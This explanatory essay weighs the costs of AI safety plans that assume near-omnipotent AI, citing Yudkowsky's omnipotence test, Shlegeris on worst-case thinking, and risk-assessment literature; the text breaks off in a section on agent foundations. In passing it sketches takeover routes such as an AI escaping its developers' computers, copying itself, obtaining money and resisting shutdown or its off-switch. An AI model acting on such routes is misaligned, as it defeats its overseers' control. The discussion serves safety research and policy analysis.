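# What is lost when AI safety planning assumes near-omnipotent AI

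## What does it mean to plan for a near-omnipotent AI?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because the system pursues aims its makers never intended. Every plan in the field rests on a capability assumption, which is an assumption about what an AI system can do. Some researchers and policymakers plan as if future AI will be able to do almost anything. They consider this cautious because they would rather waste some effort by overestimating AI than risk leaving people without a defence by underestimating it. But planning this way also has a downside, because money and researchers committed to one danger are not available for others.

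A funder with £1 million could pay programmers to repair flaws in widely used software, leaving fewer for attackers to exploit. Or it could pay theorists to look for a way to build AI that stays safe at any level of ability.

Both kinds of work already have backers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) supports an international fund for research on alignment, the effort to build AI systems that try to do what people want. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the fund's first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of up to £1 million. The AI company Anthropic backs repair work through Project Glasswing, which it launched in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its model Claude Mythos Preview before attackers do. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists up to $100 million in credits for using the model and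 $4 million in donations to organisations that support open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse.

Finding the flaws turned out to be easier than fixing them. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update said that about 530 serious open-source flaws had been reported to maintainers, who had patched 75. The company blamed a shortage of people to check reports and write patches. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gave a later count by a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, which covered flaws of every severity. By November, 217 were marked as fixed and 4,866 had been reported to maintainers with no fix on record. The true number of fixes is probably higher, because some maintainers patch without a public notice. Some reports are also false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer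 tool cURL, examined 34 of them and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Still, a million pounds' worth of skilled labour could clearly be used to check reports and write patches.

Whether a funder should pay for repairing software or for a theory of safe AI design depends on what the funder assumes AI can do. If future systems attack software much as present ones do, only faster and with less effort, then each repair closes a way in and makes the next attack harder. If instead a future AI can find a flaw in any program, however many have already been fixed, or can get in by a route no programmer has thought of, then a thousand repairs achieve almost nothing, because it needs only one opening. The theory would be useful in either case, since a design that is safe at any level of ability is also safe at a modest one. But the theorists may fail or finish too late, so a funder who expects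 the first kind of AI would be giving up a fairly sure benefit for a doubtful one by funding them.

*Opportunity Cost*, an encyclopedia entry by Henderson, defines the opportunity cost of a resource as the value of its next-best alternative use. Someone who goes to the cinema instead of reading at home pays for the ticket and also forgoes the pleasure of the book. Only the best forgone option counts, so if the funder chooses the theory, the opportunity cost is the protection the patches would have given, not that plus everything else £1 million could buy. Choosing the patches also has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the theory. It is therefore easy to show that a cautious assumption has an opportunity cost, but deciding whether the assumption is worthwhile requires comparing the value of the theory with that of the patches.

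### From demonstrated ability to near-omnipotence

Safety plans differ in how capable they assume AI will be. At the low end, a planner credits AI only with what testers have seen it do. By May 2026, that already included Mythos Preview building an attack on wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices, that would let a criminal host a convincing fake of a bank's website. Anthropic also cited AISI's finding that the model was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. But defences take time to build, so a plan based only on demonstrated abilities is out of date by the time its defences are ready.

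Forecast ability comes next, and forecasts vary widely in how much ability they predict. Anthropic's own forecast was that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, predicts much more. It argues that once AI has human-level generality, it will probably soon surpass people substantially in every capacity, including science and war. Part of its evidence is the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Even this forecast stops short of omnipotence, because a system that could outthink every general and every chemist could still need time, materials and electricity.

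*The Power of Intelligence* considers a more extreme case, a system with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that is still constrained by the laws of physics. It notes that many people tacitly assume such a system would have practically unbounded power. This is a further assumption, because unlimited cognitive ability does not by itself give unlimited control over the world. The distinction is useful to defenders because any limit on this hypothetical system also applies to every less intelligent one.

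The near-omnipotence assumption is the most extreme, because a planner who makes it cannot presume that any fact or option is out of the AI's reach. The alternative is the bounded-capability assumption, that an AI may be dangerous, and superhuman in some areas, but still faces limits that defenders can use. An assumption is conservative when it errs towards crediting AI with more ability than the evidence shows, so it can stop being conservative as new evidence arrives. For example, assuming that AI could complete both of AISI's simulated attacks was conservative until a model completed them.

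Planning for a near-omnipotent AI makes an assumption about its abilities, not its motives. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that he calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its users want. In this sense, both weak and very powerful systems can be aligned or misaligned. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, made the same distinction in its review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The review treats how difficult alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity as separate open questions. A planner who assumes near-omnipotence has assumed an answer only to the second.

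The funder's two options fall on either side of this distinction. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* challenges researchers to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and to design systems that don't attempt them. Software patches are a form of prevention, which works only against an AI with limits. Patches also hinder human criminals, including those whose AI does exactly what they want. A theory of how to make AI obey its user would not help against such criminals.

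But ability and motive interact. In *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) points out that nobody need worry about an AI resisting its off-switch until it knows that the switch exists and that pressing it would stop the AI from achieving its other goals. Some bad behaviour thus becomes possible only at a certain level of ability, so the capability assumption matters for when to do alignment research as well as for how useful patches are.

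### The omnipotence test

The clearest statement of the near-omnipotence assumption is a thought experiment on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), Yudkowsky asks an AI's designer to suppose that the system suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome just by choosing it. The designer then works out whether the code would lead to disaster if it ran with that power. If it would, the designer should treat the behaviour as a bug and write different code, however remote such power may seem.

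The test applies to advanced agents meant to act in the real world at large. It is more lenient than its name suggests, because an AI can pass either by staying aligned or by failing safely, for instance by stopping to ask a user. Yudkowsky grants that perhaps no design could use unlimited power well, or even safely. A system can still pass by detecting that something strange has happened and suspending itself. The test does not measure ability, so a weak AI could pass it and a very strong one could fail.

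Yudkowsky's main argument is an analogy with rocket software. Suppose NASA's engineers found that an alignment of four planets would crash a rocket's code and blow up its engines. Even if no such alignment were due for a hundred years, they would conclude that the program handles some general case wrongly, and they would fix it. Yudkowsky argues that a design that would predictably fail if the AI were omnipotent likewise already has a flaw.

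It follows that an advanced AI's safety should not depend on guesses about how much power it could gain, or how fast, because people have poor grounds for extreme confidence about either. Yudkowsky gives the example of a plan in which programmers watch an AI for unexpected gains in power and pause it if they see one. The plan works only if no gain comes faster than a programmer can react. A design that avoids this assumption would have the AI itself detect any new capability and pause until a programmer approved its use. Yudkowsky also prefers a narrow list of permitted plans to a list of forbidden ones, because new abilities open up options that nobody thought to forbid.

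Yudkowsky also argues that if an AI is looking for a way around a security measure, its designers have already made a mistake, even if they are confident it will find nothing. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, which states the broader design rule behind the test, compares such a system to a toaster with a tiny refrigerator inside to cool the toast.

How well the rocket analogy applies depends on how hard the repair is. NASA's engineers know how to fix a crash in their own code, but nobody has a comparable procedure for an AI, and *Non-adversarial principle* acknowledges that how to implement its rule is a major open problem. It gives the example of a shutdown button. If designers just add a goal that the button should exist, the AI gains a reason to keep people from pressing it. If they add a goal that the button should work whenever people want to press it, the AI gains a reason to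 influence what people want. The analogy supports calling such a design defective, but it doesn't help decide how much other work to postpone while researchers look for a better one.

Yudkowsky leaves room for estimates of the AI's real ability in a second line of defence. The designer first assumes every external barrier will fail, and builds an AI that is safe without them. The designer then assumes this first line has failed, and adds barriers that would hold against an AI with a realistic amount of power. One such barrier is a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, around the computers. Arbital compares these barriers to the concrete shell of a nuclear power plant, which engineers build even though the core is not supposed to melt.

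This concession matters more than its place near the end of the article suggests. Yudkowsky ranks the two lines of defence by how much a designer should rely on each, not by how much funding each should get. The first line is still a research problem, but people already know how to build the cages and patches that make up the second. Nothing in Yudkowsky's reasoning requires funders to finish the first line before paying for the second, which could delay the second for decades.

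In the comments under Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, someone objects to requiring that an AI made of many interacting subsystems, or a world with many AIs, remain safe even if one part becomes omniscient while the others do not. The objector is apparently Christiano, since another commenter calls them "Paul". The objector thought this would be a nice property but an ambitious demand, and did not expect large gaps in power to open without the AI systems that design new AI systems noticing. The value of preparing for such gaps would then depend on how likely they are, which is an empirical question. The objector also anticipated the reply that if a design fails at some large gap, nobody can be sure the real gap will be small enough, and answered that people can say fairly precisely how small a gap is small enough.

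The respondent still argued that if a system becomes unsafe when subsystem A grows much smarter than subsystem B, its designers should have made it detect A's lead and then limit A or shut down. They asked what mechanism would otherwise keep the system safe. A third commenter said that "Paul" had called the scenario unlikely, not safe.

The two sides are closer than they sound. A detector that limits A has to keep working while A is ahead, so someone must estimate how large a lead it can tolerate. The objection succeeds on this narrow point, because even the remedy proposed in the reply depends on the kind of guess about relative ability that the objector had in mind. This doesn't show that anyone can set an upper limit on the ability of the system as a whole, and the objector did not argue that they could.

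### Reasons for assuming the worst

The omnipotence test is one example of a wider habit among alignment researchers, who often assume that something will go as badly as it can. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) argues that they do this for several different reasons and tend to confuse them. Shlegeris, an alignment researcher himself, admits that he made one of these confusions days before writing.

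The first reason is that a misaligned AI is an adversary. If ten clever people check its proposals for hidden traps, it will probably devise one that they miss. Harmful actions are a tiny fraction of all possible actions, but this does not help because the AI is searching for them. Blocking only some of its strategies therefore achieves little.

The situation is different when most of the possibilities are bad but there is no adversary. Training an AI amounts to searching through a vast number of possible systems, and some researchers believe that most of the systems it could find are misaligned. But the search is not aimed at harmful systems, so if half of those it might find were aligned, humanity would have an even chance of getting an aligned one. Shlegeris had missed the distinction between this case, where the risk depends on how common bad systems are, and the case of an adversary,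 who may need only one exploitable gap.

Other reasons are methodological. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a code that survives constant eavesdropping also works in easier conditions. Alignment researchers make pessimistic assumptions in the same spirit. Some, for example, develop training methods assuming they will have no tools for inspecting a model's internals, because they want an alternative to relying on such tools. Shlegeris adds the condition that the pessimistic assumption must not make the problem impossible.

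Work on alignment does the most good where the outcome could go either way if, as Shlegeris supposes, humanity's chance of success, *p*, follows a logistic curve. The curve can be written *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *d*)), where *a* is progress on alignment and *d* is the difficulty of the problem. The benefit of a little more progress is the slope of the curve, *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at *p* = 0.01 or *p* = 0.99. Researchers who think disaster unlikely therefore have reason to concentrate on cases worse than they expect, and those who think it more likely than not have reason to concentrate on cases better than they expect. If a hostile, near-omnipotent AI would leave humanity a 1% chance, this argument counts against planning for it.

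Shlegeris adds two reasons. The first, called "Murphyjitsu", is that when a good outcome requires avoiding all of a hundred failures, each unlikely, some people should work on preventing even the far-fetched ones. The second, which Shlegeris credits to Ryan Greenblatt, is that people's plans tend to be too optimistic.

Only the argument from an adversary depends directly on how able the AI is. Shlegeris says it could be rebutted by showing that nothing is selecting for harmful actions, that no such actions exist, or that they are too hard for the adversary to find. The last rebuttal is a claim about ability, and a planner would need to assume bounded capability to support it. Even here, Shlegeris does not assume near-omnipotence. He gives less weight than Yudkowsky does to the possibility that an AI learns during training to exploit unknown physics and escape from a computer with no network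 connection. He thinks such an AI would more probably wait for its developers to put it on the internet, which they would want to do anyway to make money from it.

The argument from method can also apply to ability if a researcher chooses to assume that ability is high, as in the omnipotence test. The remaining reasons concern what training tends to produce, the overall odds, or human error, and they don't particularly support the belief that AI can do almost anything.

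Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, suggested sorting the whole list under two questions. When should people believe that things will go badly because they in fact will? And when should people focus on the cases in which things go badly, however likely those cases are? A researcher can study near-omnipotent AI for years while thinking it improbable, without being inconsistent. Problems arise when a legislator or funder mistakes the researcher's working assumption for a forecast.

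Phuong's distinction also determines what kind of criticism is relevant. Evidence that AI has limits counts against a belief in near-omnipotence, but someone who has merely chosen to work on the extreme case may already accept all of that evidence. The relevant criticism of that choice is that other work would prevent more harm.

Planning for near-omnipotent AI may do harm in four ways. Researchers may spend their careers on problems that never arise. People may fail to build defences that use known methods and work against AI of limited ability. Companies and governments may withhold AI systems that would have done more good than harm. And policymakers may stop listening to safety advocates if they come to think the advocates have exaggerated what AI can do.

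## How can a cautious assumption lead to a worse result?

A cautious assumption makes things worse when it leads a planner to pass over a plan that, by the planner's own beliefs, would have done more good. To measure how much worse, start with the expected value of each plan, which is the average of its possible results with each weighted by its probability. Let *b* be the plan with the highest expected value, and *s* the plan that would do best if the strongest assumption were true. The cost of the assumption is then

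*V*(*b*) − *V*(*s*),

where *V* is expected value under what the planner actually believes. The cost can't be negative, because no plan has a higher expected value than *b*. It is zero when *b* and *s* are the same plan, so even an absurdly strong assumption costs nothing if it leaves every decision unchanged.

### A worked example

Suppose a funder has 10 units of money to divide between developing a theory of safe AI design and funding tractable mitigations, meaning defences, such as software patches, that people already know how to build. The funder thinks there is a 20% chance that future AI will be near-omnipotent and an 80% chance that it will be bounded. Each unit spent on theory lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point in either case. Each unit spent on mitigations lowers it by 3 points if AI is bounded but not at all if it is near-omnipotent. These numbers are invented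 to illustrate the method.

| Plan | Gain if AI is near-omnipotent (20%) | Gain if AI is bounded (80%) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on theory | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All on mitigations | 0 | 30 | 24 |

A worst-case planner chooses the plan that does best if the most harmful possibility is true, and so puts everything into theory, which yields 10 points. An expected-value planner chooses the plan with the best average and puts everything into mitigations, which yield 0.8 × 30 = 24 points on average. The worst-case assumption therefore lowers the average result by 14 points.

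This result depends heavily on how likely near-omnipotence is and how much worse a catastrophe would be in that case. If *q* is the probability of near-omnipotence, a unit of mitigations is worth 3(1 − *q*) points on average and a unit of theory is worth 1, so theory is the better choice once *q* exceeds 2/3. The funder may also think that a catastrophe caused by near-omnipotent AI would be worse, perhaps because nobody would survive to recover from it. If the funder counts that catastrophe *w* times as much, a unit of theory is worth *qw* + (1 − *q*), and theory is better once *w* exceeds 2(1 − *q*)/*q*, which is 8 when *q* = 0.2.

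Under the formula, an optimistic assumption can also lead to a worse result. A funder who is 80% sure that AI will be near-omnipotent but plans for bounded AI gets 6 points on average instead of 10.

Most real spending has diminishing returns, which makes the loss from assuming the worst smaller. Suppose the first unit of mitigations still removes 3 points of risk in the bounded case, but each further unit removes 0.3 points less than the one before. The best plan then puts 6 units into mitigations and 4 into theory, for an average gain of 14.8 points, and assuming the worst loses 4.8 points instead of 14. Most of that loss comes from skipping the first few units of mitigations, which remove the most risk.

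### How caution compounds

A planner can also reach an extreme assumption by accident, by combining several moderate ones. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, described how this happened at US agencies that regulate cancer risks. To estimate the danger from a chemical, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) combined figures for how much of it factories emit, how much reaches people, and how likely a given dose is to cause cancer. Its assessors tended to pick a high figure for each. Some of their estimates assumed that a person spends their entire life outdoors at the most polluted spot.

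If a risk is the product of five independent factors, and assessors set each at twice its expected value, their estimate is 2⁵ = 32 times the expected risk. In practice, when analysts tried just two values for each of three factors in the risk from perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, their highest estimate was 35,000 times their lowest.

*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen 1994) treats the problem more generally, using factors that follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Suppose a planner multiplies three such factors, independent and equally spread out, and sets each at its 95th percentile, a value that has only a 5% chance of being too low. On the logarithmic scale, each factor is then 1.645 standard deviations above its median, and their sum is 3 × 1.645 = 4.935 above its own median. But the standard deviation of the sum is only √3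 ≈ 1.73 times that of a single factor, because a high value of one factor often offsets a low value of another. Dividing 4.935 by √3 gives 2.85 standard deviations, or about the 99.8th percentile. The planner intended a 5% risk of underestimating the danger but ended up with a risk of about 0.2%.

The difference matters more when the factors are very uncertain. If the 95th percentile of each factor is ten times its median, the planner's estimate is 1,000 times the median risk, while the real 95th percentile of the product is about 54 times the median.

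Forecasts about AI often multiply probabilities in this way. To take control from people, a misaligned system might have to escape its developer's computers, copy itself elsewhere, obtain money and resist attempts to shut it down. If a planner's best estimate is that each step has a 30% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the overall chance is 0.8%. If the planner raises each estimate to 60% as a precaution, the overall chance becomes 13%.

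But independence is a doubtful assumption here. A system that is better than expected at hacking will probably also be better than expected at persuasion, since both draw on general ability. If the logarithms of Bogen's three factors had pairwise correlations of 0.5, the product would be at about the 98th percentile. If they were perfectly correlated, it would be at the 95th, as the planner intended. Compounding is therefore a weaker criticism of AI forecasts than of the EPA's, because a factory's emissions are unrelated to how mice develop tumours.

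Simulation can avoid this problem. *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) compares single cautious estimates with the results of Monte Carlo methods, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each factor and records the range of outcomes. A planner who has that range can decide how cautious to be once, at the end, rather than at every step.

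Exaggerating dangers does more damage when some are exaggerated more than others, because planners may then rank them wrongly. Nichols and Zeckhauser give the example of two substances, one twice as risky as the other. If assessors overstate the greater risk by a factor of 2 and the lesser by a factor of 10, the safer substance will look two and a half times as dangerous as the riskier one, and a regulator who trusts those figures will control the wrong substance.

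Something like this nearly happened in 1985, when the EPA tightened its limit on lead in petrol. The agency expected the rule to spare 150,000 children from potentially hazardous lead levels and possibly to prevent 5,000 deaths a year from heart and circulatory disease. Critics objected that refiners would replace the lead with benzene, which causes cancer. The EPA had estimated the benzene risk by extrapolating from workers who breathed more than 1,000 times the usual concentration, but it had counted only effects of lead that researchers had seen at or near everyday levels. Nichols and Zeckhauser think this mismatch might have blocked the rule. It didn't, partly because even the inflated estimate for benzene from service stations was under four cancers a year.

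Researchers disagreed about whether regulators were too cautious overall. Resources' *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?* reported that every re-evaluation proposed up to then, including those for arsenic and dioxin, had lowered the estimated risk, generally about tenfold. This is some evidence of excess caution, but people may have proposed those chemicals for review because the estimates looked high. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US workplace-safety agency argued that Congress might be wrong to think risk experts were overcautious. An assessor can also overstate every hazard on a list and still understate the total risk if the list omits the worst hazard. People who fear that AI will find a route nobody has imagined are worried about this kind of omission.

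### Keeping fear out of the probabilities

Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that risk aversion, a common defence of high estimates, is a reason to pay more to avoid a bad outcome but not to misjudge how likely it is. Many people would pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1-in-1,000 chance of fire, an expected loss of only $100, without believing that the house will burn down.

Misjudging the odds can increase the danger that a person fears. Suppose someone must be exposed to one of two chemicals. The first causes cancer in 1 person in 10,000 each year. The second is probably harmless, but there is a 5% chance that it causes cancer in 1 person in 1,000 each year, so its average risk is 1 in 20,000. Someone who chooses the first because its worst case is milder doubles their chance of getting cancer. Risk aversion doesn't justify this choice, because with either chemical the person either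 gets cancer or doesn't, and only the probability differs.

In the funder's example, someone who dreads extinction should therefore raise *w*, the weight on the worse catastrophe, and leave *q* unchanged. Raising either one can lead to the same decision, but the two changes are open to different objections. Evidence that AI has limits should lower *q*, but it doesn't show that extinction matters less. A funder who merges the two into one vague sense of danger can't tell which objections to answer.

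Planners can also adopt part of a worst-case assumption. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) studies optimisation problems with uncertain data, such as loading a lorry with the most valuable goods without exceeding its weight limit. If each item's weight is uncertain within a known range, the most cautious method assumes every item is as heavy as it could be. This guarantees that the lorry is never overloaded, but it leaves a lot of goods behind. In Bertsimas and Sim's method, the planner instead chooses a number Γ (gamma) and finds the most valuable load that stays within the limit even if any Γ of the items are at their heaviest. The price of robustness is the value the planner gives up for this protection.

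A moderate Γ often provides nearly all the safety. If the weights vary independently and symmetrically around their expected values, the chance of an overload is at most e^(−Γ²/(2*n*)), where *n* is the number of uncertain items. With 200 items, guarding against 43 of them being at their heaviest (Γ = 43) brings that chance below 1%. Guarding against the other 157 as well reduces the lorry's load to remove a remaining risk of less than 1%.

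Assuming near-omnipotence is like setting Γ equal to *n*, since it treats every limit on the AI as if it will fail. If the limits fail independently and by chance, that is far more protection than anyone needs. But the calculation holds only if nobody chooses the weights. If a saboteur could add weight to every item at once, the most cautious method would be the right one, and a misaligned AI may be more like a saboteur than like chance.

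### Precautions that create risks

Precautions also carry risks. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, criticised the rule that regulators should restrict an activity until its proponents have shown that it is safe. He argued that regulating and doing nothing both create risks, so anyone who applied the rule consistently would have to forbid every option, including the precaution itself.

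Sunstein thinks the rule seems usable only because people consider some risks and overlook the rest. One cause is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size. It leads people to notice the harm a new technology might do more readily than the benefits they would lose by stopping it. Sunstein doesn't object to spending money to guard against unlikely disasters, and he gives preventing terrorism as a reasonable case.

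Planners who worry about AI could answer that they reserve extreme precaution for human extinction. Most side effects of a precaution are trivial by comparison, so the rule would no longer forbid everything. This answer works only if the precaution doesn't itself make extinction more likely. In the funder's example, putting everything into theory leaves the risk of catastrophe in the bounded case 20 points higher than it had to be. If AI of limited ability could also end humanity, for instance by helping someone engineer a pandemic, the funder has raised the risk of extinction in the case it considers four times as likely.

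### Does solving the hardest case solve the easier ones?

The example assumes that theory works equally well against both kinds of AI. This reflects Shlegeris's argument in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that a solution to a hard case carries over to easier ones. The argument is sound if three conditions hold.

A cautious assumption protects people only if a solution exists under it. Shlegeris points out that cryptographers who assume a constant eavesdropper benefit even if they fail, because they learn that they must find another way to keep the eavesdropper out. A failed attempt at a theory of AI safety would be informative in the same way, but it would protect nobody in the meantime. The 10 points in the example therefore have to be an average that includes the chance of failure, such as a 20% chance of a theory that removes 50 points of risk.

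The solution also has to arrive in time. Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) is a dialogue between Amber, who has invested in a company that makes trading drones, and Coral, a computer-security expert. Coral tells her that a secure version of such a novel product would take at least two more years or 50% more development time, whichever is less, and calls even this very optimistic. She adds that developers can always speed up a careful process by dropping the care, so a careless rival with the same resources will finish first. These are a fictional character's estimates, not measurements. But if they are even roughly right for AI, a design that is safe at any level of ability will tend to arrive after less safe ones are already in use. Mitigations can help before then, because each patch starts to work when people install it.

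Finally, the solution mustn't have such large drawbacks that people choose something else. OpenBSD is an operating system whose developers put security first. Coral says it can't do a tenth of what the more popular Ubuntu does, because they could never check that much code. An AI design with the same drawback might be safe in every situation and still protect few people, because companies would sell more useful systems instead. Coral accepts that fixing bugs as they appear is probably the better use of resources when software can't destroy anything important.

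Many alignment researchers look for what they call competitive solutions, which developers would adopt even under commercial pressure. According to Shlegeris, they do this largely for methodological reasons, and don't necessarily believe that AI developers will fail to cooperate. But a design that must be safe even if the AI's abilities are unlimited, with no cooperation between developers and no loss of usefulness, has to handle several worst cases at once. Each requirement is reasonable by itself, but there may be no design that meets all of them.

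### Where effort changes the odds

Even when the hardest case can be solved, success may be so unlikely that effort hardly matters. In the logistic curve that Shlegeris uses, the odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*) = e^*x*, where *p* is the chance of success and *x* is progress minus difficulty. Each extra unit of progress multiplies the odds by e ≈ 2.72, whatever they were before, but this adds little to the chance of success when the odds are very low.

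The effect on the probability varies much more. Differentiating *p* with respect to *x* gives e^(−*x*)/(1 + e^(−*x*))², which is the slope *p*(1 − *p*) from Shlegeris's argument. This slope equals 1/4 − (*p* − 1/2)², so it is largest when *p* is 1/2.

Coral uses this reasoning to explain why she won't help with Amber's drones. She puts the odds against the project at 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might improve those odds fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, which would raise the chance of success by only about four in a million. For a project that starts at even odds, the same fivefold improvement would raise the chance of success from 50% to 83%.

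Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) extends the argument to problems of unknown difficulty. It is about whether humanity, if it survives, will achieve a very good future, and it opens with the example of a city council. A campaigner may give a bill an even chance of passing either because the councillors are undecided or because the mayor has already settled the matter and nobody outside knows which way. Lobbying is worth more in the first case, even though the probability is the same.

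If *m* is the planner's average estimate of *p*, the expected gain from a unit of effort is proportional to *m*(1 − *m*) minus the variance of *p*. With undecided councillors, this quantity is 0.25. If the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.24, so it falls to about 0.01. This complicates a common shortcut for comparing causes. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* describes the shortcut, which multiplies a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness, using the mean for any uncertain factor. It works if the planner averages the tractability itself. A planner who calculates tractability from the average chance of success gets 0.25 when the right answer is about 0.01.

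Suppose humanity would have a 1% chance against a hostile, near-omnipotent AI and an even chance against a bounded one. Work that improves the odds by the same small percentage in both cases would then raise humanity's chance about 25 times as much in the bounded case. If the bounded case is also four times as likely, the expected benefit there is about 100 times as large. By this standard, the funder's example favored theory, because in it a unit of money achieved as much against near-omnipotent AI as against bounded AI.

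Those ratios hold only if effort shifts the odds equally in both cases, and it may not. Forethought warns that effort affects the odds very differently from problem to problem, so a theoretical breakthrough might improve bad odds far more than any number of patches could. It estimates that uncertainty about difficulty makes work toward a very good future about 60% less effective than it would otherwise seem, which it considers a modest correction given how little anyone knows.

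The logistic argument doesn't justify assuming whatever would make planners' work worthwhile. When Amber proposes to act as if Coral were wrong, since otherwise she can't win, Coral replies that a person might do this once in a lifetime, but anyone who makes a habit of it will soon be planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. Optimistic assumptions compound, as cautious ones do. If a defence depends on five independent limits to an AI's ability, each 80% likely to hold, the chance that all five hold is only about one in three.

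### Extreme losses and adversaries

Defenders of the strong assumption can accept this arithmetic but object that it leaves out how bad the worst outcome would be. The economist Martin Weitzman made the classic version of this argument about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). For many risks, probability falls so quickly as losses get larger that the largest losses barely affect the average. For a heavy-tailed risk, it falls more slowly. If a loss ten times as large is always one-tenth as likely, losses between 10 and 100 add as much to the average as losses between 1 and 10, and so do losses between 100 and 1,000. The average then has no upper limit, and the most extreme possibilities dominate it however improbable they are. Weitzman argued that extreme warming might be a risk of this kind, because scientists have too little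 evidence to rule it out with much confidence.

The same reasoning can reverse the funder's decision. If a bounded AI would kill a million people and a near-omnipotent one would kill all 8 billion, then *w* is 8,000. Theory is then the better choice if the probability of near-omnipotence exceeds about 1 in 4,000. Some people would set *w* even higher, because extinction would also prevent every future life.

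This is the most powerful argument for the strong assumption, and it is hard to dismiss. But it depends on theory reducing the extreme risk by a worthwhile amount, which the logistic argument calls into question. If each unit spent on theory lowered the risk from near-omnipotent AI by a thousandth of a point instead of a whole one, *w* would have to be about 1,000 times as large to have the same effect. The argument also depends on the extreme losses coming mainly from near-omnipotent AI. If an AI with real limits could also cause extinction, the weight applies to both columns of the table, and mitigations are again the better choice.

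Another defence is that planners shouldn't rely on averages when an opponent is choosing the outcome. Shlegeris also argued that an opponent looks for the rare failures that chance would almost never produce. In a companion dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Coral adds that a system with no flaws would be safe however clever the attacker was. Security experts therefore try to remove flaws rather than estimate how often people will stumble on them.

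This is a good reason to assume that an AI will choose the most harmful option it can find, but not that it can find every option, because an adversary usually can't choose how capable it is. The funder can assume the worst about what each kind of AI would do, then average over which kind will exist. In the example, the 3 points per unit for mitigations should already account for an AI that looks for gaps between them. The distinction between behavior and ability is less clear if an AI can improve itself or hide what it can do, since its ability is then partly its own choice. It is also less clear with human attackers, who can pick the strongest model they can get.

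### Planning without reliable probabilities

Every calculation so far has assumed a probability. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can supply one for AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules and the deck. AI risk has neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model, so forecasters rely on personal judgment, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the consequences of each policy are just as uncertain, and that sometimes it is unclear even whether they would be good or bad. They also argue that giving extinction infinite weight tends to produce absurd conclusions.

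The objection also applies to critics of the strong assumption. If nobody can justify a 20% chance of near-omnipotent AI, critics can't show that assuming it loses 14 points. Nichols and Zeckhauser faced a similar problem in cancer research, where scientists had no objective way to tell which method of extrapolating from mice to people was right. They concluded that until biology improved, regulators could only ask a number of experts for their subjective odds. That approach is less persuasive for AI, where experts disagree so widely. But a funder doesn't always need an exact figure. In the example, it is enough to know whether the probability is above or below 2/3, and people who disagree about whether it is 1% or 30% can still agree that it is below.

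Narayanan and Kapoor advise policymakers to seek robust policies instead, meaning ones that help, or at least do no harm, if their key assumptions turn out to be wrong. They count many measures for resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, as robust. However, this standard doesn't settle the funder's choice, because both options meet it. Theory helps in both cases, and mitigations help in one and do no harm in the other.

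A funder can choose without probabilities by limiting regret, the gap between what a plan achieves and what the best plan for that situation would have achieved. Spending everything on theory risks a regret of 20 points, if AI turns out to be bounded. Spending everything on mitigations risks a regret of 10, if AI turns out to be near-omnipotent. Spending a third of the money on theory and two-thirds on mitigations keeps the regret to 6.7 points in either case, the lowest maximum any split can achieve. If a near-omnipotent catastrophe counts eight times as much, the same rule means spending 8 of the 10 units on theory. A funder who doesn't use probabilities therefore still has to decide how much worse one catastrophe would be than the other.

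## Has research gone to problems that may never arise?

Researchers have spent years studying AI far more capable than any that existed at the time, and some of that work may never be useful. But most of it did not depend on the assumption that AI can do almost anything, and few people seem to have been doing it.

### Agent foundations

From 2013, MIRI's main project was agent foundations, mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner would learn about the world and decide what to do. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explained why they thought testing alone could not make a superintelligent system safe. Their example was a search program that two researchers had asked to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on its circuit board into a radio that picked up signals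 from nearby computers. It would not have found this trick in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. A smarter system could find much stranger tricks, so its designers would need to understand why it should behave well in situations that nobody had tested.

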